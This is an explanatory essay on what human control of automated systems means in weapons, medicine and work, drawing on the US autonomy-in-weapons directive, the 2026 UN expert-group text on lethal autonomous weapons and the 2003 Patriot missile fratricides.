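# What human control means in war, medicine and work, and what carries over to general-purpose AI agents

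## What human control is and what it is for

Human control of automated systems means people's powers and duties to direct and stop a machine that can act without them, and to answer for what it does. Military commanders, doctors and employers all work under rules that require some human control, but the phrase covers very different situations. A commander who halts a missile protects someone who may never learn of the decision. A clinician who overrides a computer's proposed dose also protects someone else, but that person is usually close by, wants treatment and can refuse it. A worker who contests a dismissal by software is herself the affected person, meaning the person the system's decision falls on. She has no control over the system and wants somebody with authority to review her case.

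### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch (2012), in a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by the human's place in this loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is active. The same terms work in medicine, where a doctor who must sign each prescription is in the loop, and a nurse who watches an automatic pump and can stop it is on the loop.

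A person's position in the loop is a poor guide to whether they make any difference. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as effectively out of the loop if its supervisor had too little influence. But in *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) deliberately count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as a human in the loop, effective or not, because lawmakers regularly put people into these positions without making sure they can do the job. They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. An elevator has no human in the loop if its task is only to travel between floors, since elevator operators are gone, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. So an organisation can meet a human-in-the-loop rule just by describing its system differently.

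Kevin Baum and Johann Laux have proposed a cleaner test, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without them, and on the loop if it would run anyway but they can prevent, change or override the result. On this view, someone who must approve every output is in the loop, but they provide no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine. Being in the loop is therefore not always a stronger safeguard than being on the loop, contrary to a common assumption.

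### Stopping and supervising

Interruptibility is the ability of a person to halt a system in time and leave it in a condition that does no further harm, which engineers call a safe state. Often there is too little time for a person to intervene. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer as saying that the operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has half a second to override it. There can also be no safe state to return to. Switching off a ventilator, for example, endangers a patient who depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

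Accountable supervision means that an identified person or body must monitor a system, can correct it, and is liable for failing to do so. It can exist even when nobody could have stopped a particular action, as when a hospital board answers for software that it reviews every month. Someone can also have the power to stop a system without being accountable for it, such as a passer-by who presses an emergency stop.

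*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes its description of a supervisor's job from the human-factors theorist Thomas Sheridan, who split it into five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look normal. Much of the useful work therefore happens before the machine starts and after it finishes.

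### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea. It requires that a person understand the system and its setting well enough to decide, and that the decision affect what the system does. The phrase grew out of an argument about British weapons policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

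Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group, set the two positions side by side. The group's complaint was that bare "human control" rules nothing out, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, with at least three elements:

- Information: the operator and planners know the target area, why the system has suggested this target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
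- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

On this view, human control has to cover "individual attacks". If a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings, the person who launched it no longer has meaningful control, however careful the launch was.

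As the phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, people stopped specifying what was to be controlled. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that they did not say whether they meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Governments have since chosen other terms, such as "judgment" in the US directive on autonomous weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" has also spread beyond the military. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes its use in many other contexts, and an encyclopedia entry, *Meaningful human control*, lists automated driving and medical decision support among them.

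### Tracking and tracing

Many of these later uses rest on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It starts from a philosophical theory in which people are morally responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. It then treats the machine as part of that process and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

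The first condition is tracking. The system's behaviour has to vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a counterfactual test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A weapon tracks the presence of children at a target if, across a suitable range of circumstances, it would register children if they were there and would not register them if they were absent. Its commander has a strong reason not to fire on children, so it must also hold fire when they are present. A good record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

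The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it cannot recognise children but assume the commander will allow for that, while the commander accepts full responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The condition fails because no one person has all the understanding it requires.

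Neither condition requires a person to pull the trigger, a point that was in dispute. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others held that someone must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control can work at a distance, through good procedures and sound understanding beforehand, though they doubted that commanders yet understood such weapons well enough. They also distinguish control from good conduct. A commander who is guilty of knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still satisfies both conditions.

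The theory's weak point is the word "relevant", which leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Veluwenkamp argues that they must be reasons that really count, not just whatever moves the person in charge. But he sees a difficulty with this, because if such reasons hold for everybody, tracking them cannot show whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues reply that roles settle the matter, because people have particular reasons as supervisors or as members of an institution. That works well for a doctor, whose role is to serve the patient, but less well for an employer. Suppose scheduling software faithfully follows an employer's reasons for cutting hours, and the manager who runs it understands it and accepts the blame. On the 2018 account, the software could pass both tests even though the workers have no say.

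At work, "control" also means the employer's power over the worker, and courts use it to decide who counts as an employee. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess, pay or discipline workers, extends that power. Requiring humans to stay in control of such software may only strengthen managers' power over workers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines having control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not one has power over anything else. By that definition, a dismissed worker has lost control even if a manager approved every step.

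### Five purposes

People who call for human control usually want one of five things, and they seldom say which.

The most familiar purpose of human control is safety. A person is there to catch the machine's mistakes, so they should be placed where mistakes are most common, which only testing can show. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud accused people and began to take their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 percent of its fraud findings wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewed the case. The gap is only a rough measure of what reviewers achieved, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 percent is still a very high error rate. In other settings, such as a ship's defence against missiles, there may be no time for human review.

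Some people want human control mainly so that someone can be held responsible. For that purpose, the person's exact position in the process matters less than assigning responsibility clearly in advance and giving that person enough explanation to judge when to trust the system. Others think it violates human dignity for a machine to decide that someone dies, however accurate the machine is. Clear liability does not answer this objection, and most versions of it require a person to make the last decision before the harm.

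A fourth purpose is consent and democratic say, which gives the affected people part of the control. A prisoner who wants to challenge a risk score needs to know how it was produced, and an operator's override button doesn't help him. The last purpose is trust in the institution, and the appearance of control can be enough to create it. A backup driver may reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer. This purpose is the most open to abuse, because a rule written for safety can come to provide only reassurance while its wording stays the same.

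Crootof and colleagues give a longer list of nine roles, some of which have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving a job. They warn that roles can conflict, and that nobody can tell whether adding a human has worked without knowing which role the human was meant to fill.

Specialists do not share a vocabulary for human control. Between March and May 2024, researchers interviewed twelve people for two hours each about eight systems, from an ordinary car to a drone that searches for a chosen face. The twelve came from philosophy, engineering, the military and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and all had more than ten years' experience in their fields. Interviewers showed them three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control, and how. The answers produced 156 distinctions. Even after the researchers merged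 those that differed only in wording, none appeared in all twelve interviews, and the average overlap between two people's lists was about 0.18, where 1 would mean identical lists. Some of this variation is probably an artefact of the very small sample and of a method that encourages people to think of new contrasts.

### When the human is there and control is not

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. Human Rights Watch saw this danger in C-RAM. Singer reports that few of its operators will challenge a machine they think has better judgment. Having only half a second to override it makes this worse, but people also defer to machines when they have far more time.

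A person may be blamed for a system's failure even when they had little real control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a similar way, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and operators relied on a misleading reading instead. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she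 points out that other people had designed the control room and that managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew to be faulty. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies the same concern to current British and EU law, and warns against making scapegoats of people for failures outside their control.

### Three questions

Article 36's three elements from 2013 still cover most of what one needs to know about a case, in a hospital or a warehouse as much as in war. They have one gap. They require a human act to start an attack and do not mention stopping one. With that added, there are three questions to put to any system:

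- Who can stop it, how quickly, and what happens to the affected person when it stops?
- What must a human know and decide, and does that person have the time and information to decide otherwise?
- Who answers for the result, and did they have enough control to make that fair?

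## What weapons rules require: the US directive and the UN text of 2026

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed by consensus on what an international text might contain. Neither document requires a person to approve every attack. Under both, people do much of their work before launch, when they test the weapon and decide where it may go and what it may hit. The US directive is far more specific, but it binds only the US military, which can rewrite it.

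### Three classes of weapon

The American policy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a new version in January 2023. In its current form, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator decides:

- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
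- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but operators have a way to step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these classes to humans "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop".

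The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target. The operator can choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a category, such as every tank of a certain model. A homing missile that locks on after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that its seeker will find only the chosen target. Its classification therefore depends partly on how people use it. A missile fired at a lone ship in open water easily fits the definition, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait may end up selecting the target itself.

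### Judgment without manual control

US policy requires designers to build weapons of every class so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy neither requires manual control nor prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The judgment it requires is about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". Journalists often report wrongly that the policy requires manual control, and some have reported that it bans lethal autonomous weapons.

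A commander might send an armed drone to patrol a stretch of sea for an hour and attack any warship of a certain type. If she has also considered what else might be sailing there, these limits on target, area and time could satisfy the directive. That holds even though she doesn't select or see the individual ships it hits, and nobody steers the drone or approves its shots. The mission would probably fail Article 36's test of control over individual attacks, since the drone may hit several ships.

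The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A crew facing a volley of missiles has seconds to act and is mostly shooting at machines, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days and may kill civilians. A single fixed level would be too strict for the crew or too lax for the planner. But the word sets no minimum. Defense officials decide what is appropriate, and an outsider who disagrees has no test to point to. Most of the directive's practical force therefore comes from its more concrete duties.

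### From testing to approval

The military has to test each weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An enemy will jam a weapon's communications, feed it false signals and set out decoys, so good results on a test range without these countermeasures don't prove much. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected. When engineers change the software, they have to test again to confirm that the critical safety features still work, and officials can order extra tests for each new operating state. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would lead to more testing, so it is hard to field a weapon that keeps learning in use.

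The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The testing is therefore not meant to eliminate risk, and the directive explicitly rejects never firing as the way to make a weapon safe.

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is the directive's closest equivalent to a general rule about stopping. Its advantage over an emergency button is that it doesn't depend on a person noticing that something has gone wrong, because permission to attack expires unless someone renews it. But renewal requires a working communications link. The Congressional Research Service says one attraction of lethal autonomous weapons is that they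 could operate where an enemy has cut or degraded communications. In those conditions, a weapon that needs renewed permission can only stop.

The directive gives people less uniform powers to intervene. By definition, operators can end an engagement under way only if they supervise the weapon. Every weapon's interface must include clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate its functions. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the directive does not specify how quickly any of this must work, which matters because a C-RAM operator has only half a second to act.

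The interface must also clearly show operators which actions they have to take, which the system will take, and the system's status. The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do under realistic conditions. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive has no penalties of its own, so military law and the law of war determine who is responsible if a strike goes wrong.

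Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design and plans. They check whether the weapon allows for human judgment and will stay within its limits, how it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials look for evidence that the controls and training work. They must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures later change enough to fall outside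 the approval, the weapon needs both reviews again.

The exemptions from senior review are broad:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that target equipment in order to defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels.
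- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, for example by jamming it.

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover situations in which a supervisor is likely to have very little time to intervene. They make more sense if they rest on the type of target, since an incoming rocket has nobody in it, than if they rest on confidence in the supervisor's veto.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver doesn't cover the general requirements for testing, interfaces and training. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.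 The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest when the research service updated its primer on 26 March 2026.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or any system that is not a weapon. Some of these exclusions are easy to understand, because an unguided shell does not select targets and an operator who steers a missile by wire already controls it.

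The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Software that chose which enemy computers to attack would therefore fall outside it, however much damage the software did. So would a general-purpose AI model that summarises intelligence or plans supply routes, unless it became part of a weapon system. A program that recommends targets is harder to classify. The directive applies when a semi-autonomous weapon points out and ranks targets, but a separate planning tool that does the same could count as ordinary software. A military could therefore comply fully with the directive and still have no equivalent rule for much of the AI that shapes its attacks.

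### The UN draft and what became of it

The UN text was written under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. In 2023 those states asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning what an agreement might contain, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a running draft after each round of talks.

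The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS complied with international law. Unlike the US directive, the draft listed measures states should take to secure that control, including limits on how many attacks a weapon could make by itself.

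The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without formally missing its deadline. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September and describes the result as significantly watered down. The most detailed list of cuts is in 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean news magazine article that compares the chair's draft of June 2026 with the published report. The table lists the main provisions of the December draft and what is known about what happened to them.

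| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Ban dropped, according to 한겨레21 |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States to refrain | Dropped on 3 September |
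| Chain of command | States to keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control | Still in the draft of 3 September |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Dropped, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Number of engagements | Limit, along with limits on target types, duration and area | Limit on number dropped, according to 한겨레21 |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the weapon without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
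| Stopping | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch and 한겨레21 list |

In den Bosch removed the provision on making and transferring unlawful weapons, and left the matter for future negotiations, after a dispute over whether to use "shall" or "should". He explained on 3 September, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. He thought the weaker "should" might dilute obligations that states already have.

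It is unclear whether the adopted text kept the clause on mission parameters. The magazine 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions. But a few hours before adoption, Turkey's delegate said for the record that "paragraph 36D" did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised, which suggests the clause was still in the text then. Delegates may have cut it that night, or the magazine may have counted a rewritten clause as a deleted one.

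It is also unclear whether the deactivation clause, the fourth measure in the December draft, survived. During the final week, the Red Cross delegate remarked that the fourth measure required only that users "can" do something, which fits a clause about being able to deactivate a weapon. That suggests the clause was still there a few days before the end, and neither list of cuts includes it. But a list of deletions is weak evidence for what remains, particularly after a night of hurried editing. Anyone relying on the UN text for a duty to be able to switch a weapon off would need to check the report itself, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

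Even in the December version, the rule on stopping a weapon was undemanding. Because it said "and/or", a weapon that destroyed or disabled itself after a set time could comply even if nobody could recall it. That may be the most practical way to make a mine or a loitering munition safe, but someone who saw a school bus approaching before the time ran out might have no way to stop the weapon.

### "Control and human judgment"

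Delegates spent much of the final week on a seemingly trivial change, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with some garbled passages, records why.

Israel's delegate objected that the original phrase could be read as requiring ongoing human control while a weapon operates. In his view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Pakistan's delegate, by contrast, feared that if "human" applied only to judgment, readers might conclude that a machine could supply the control. Norway was also sceptical of the new order but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs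 kept the substance. One of those paragraphs stated that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", and another dealt with the role of context.

The dispute over wording reflected a more important disagreement about whether a careful decision before launch is enough. The chair's draft at that point allowed indirect control "provided" that people had determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that it would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate saw a loophole, because a state could meet this requirement by making its forecast in good faith, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. She distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, which even a diligent commander may lack.

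Ireland proposed that people should remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway's delegate answered that the proposal did not call for constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one. She pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change.

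On Norway's reading, an interceptor that flies for ten seconds might need no human intervention, because little can change in that time. Civilians may move into the area while a drone searches for six hours, so its users would need either a communications link to it or much tighter limits on where and when it could attack. This distinction is sensible, but it would restrict long missions in places where communications fail, which is where some militaries most want autonomous weapons.

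The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting IHL, took a position that both sides could partly accept. Its delegate said that existing IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, the delegate said.

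The ICRC was much firmer about the measures that follow. It said that limits on time, area and targets should be a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details would vary, and it wanted the cap on the number of engagements restored. It also asked states to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature. Unlike a tank, a house is a military object only while soldiers are using it, and they may have left by the time the weapon strikes.

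Israel, Canada, South Korea and the United States saw the measures as options to choose from according to the situation. The chair's compromise was an opening line that made them neither mandatory nor optional, as Norway's delegate noted with approval. That may have been the only way to get consensus, but it leaves unclear whether a commander may skip a measure.

Turkey was the most explicit about what it did not accept. Hours before adoption, it said that references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point was hardly controversial, since Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC had all said much the same. Turkey went further than they did by insisting that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

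### Predictable, traceable, explainable

The June 2026 draft also had a clause, absent in December, requiring states to be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain what LAWS do. 한겨레21 gives the example of a system trained to recognise fighters with rifles, which might learn to look for people holding anything long and thin, and attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. A state that cannot explain how the system selects targets may not discover the error until after an attack, and may not discover it even then if it has kept no record.

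Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The four terms do not appear in the final report.

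Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced account that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text during the last 15 hours and removed the words "predictable and reliable". Human Rights Watch also names both countries among those that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. If these accounts are right, the United States opposed language that resembles its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires relevant personnel to be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology, and the AI principles it incorporates include "traceable" and "reliable". The most likely explanation is that American officials accept such standards when they can define, amend and waive them, but resist putting them in an international text that others might later turn into law.

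The United States wants to keep its freedom of action, but it also argues that existing law is enough. Its delegates opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects because another provision already required lawful use. In a 2018 paper, the United States also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If so, a rule that kept a person in charge of every step could lead to more deaths. But the benefit depends on how a particular weapon performs, which is a reason to want evidence that people can predict and trace its behaviour.

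Russia's stated position is simpler. At September's preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, the Russian delegate called human control an important part of complying with IHL, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said each state should decide on the specific forms and methods, and he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. On that view, a state could call almost any arrangement human control, which is the problem Article 36 identified in British policy in 2013.

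Human Rights Watch also complains that the report narrows its scope from all international law to IHL. The chair's summary uses a slightly wider category, "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway's delegate had read a similar American phrase as including human rights law wherever it applies in war. The difference could matter to victims, because human rights law may give them claims that IHL doesn't.

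### A wide definition

The report's opening definition, in paragraph 25, describes a LAWS as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system. In den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on its purpose or primary function. He also recorded that a weapon still counts if people set the category of targets and the weapon selects from it. The US directive distinguishes between a specific group of targets and a general category in much the same way.

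In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the phrase "operating together" may have large consequences. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", which he takes to mean necessary for the weapon to work. In a modern network, one sensor may detect an object, a separate program may analyse the data and any of several weapons may fire, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new definition could make each of these a component of an autonomous weapon, even if nobody built it as one. States might then have to review the legality of equipment they have never considered a weapon. The point is unsettled, because In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

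A general-purpose AI model that analyses images is not a weapon, and on its own it falls outside the American Directive 3000.09. But under Sari's literal reading of paragraph 25, the same model might become part of a weapon system when its output is used in an autonomous attack.

### The November conference

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November 2026 Review Conference, gives a higher figure, but supporting a binding instrument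 is not quite the same as agreeing to negotiate one under the convention.

In September, Austria's delegate argued that the group's report fell well below expectations but gave negotiators a solid basis, and that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority could not start negotiations if other states objected.

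On 20 November the conference agreed only that the expert group will go on drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Existing IHL still applies to every autonomous weapon. For most purposes, each government decides whether its commanders must also be able to call one back.

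## When a human approves each strike: Patriot missiles and AI-assisted target lists

A soldier who can approve or stop every shot has more formal control than either the US directive or the UN text requires. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews with that power shot down two allied aircraft with Patriot missiles, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

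### One minute and one symbol

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. MIT Technology Review described how Patriot operators saw icons on a screen showing how their computers had classified objects. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), one crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

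The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the lack of an identification signal. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

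The crew had few ways to check. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could send the encrypted query but didn't have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

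### The second look that fired

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to check each shot before it was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed.

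On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

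US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, that each report made the others more confident, and that the centre then ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the director didn't know what his order would do, whereas in Central Command's, several people agreed, but their agreement was weak evidence because they weren't checking independently.

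The Patriot's overall record makes the failures harder to see. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and almost certainly stopped them all. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. That is a low rate, but they were also two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of engagements.

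The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far less could confuse it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against using the automatic mode more widely.

### Who answered for it

Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board listed eight contributing factors, each the result of an organisation's work and none apparently criminal. They included the classification criteria, the training, the missing codes and the route that planners gave returning aircraft.

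In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The reprimand would have come close to making the director a moral crumple zone, but the military didn't hold anyone else responsible either.

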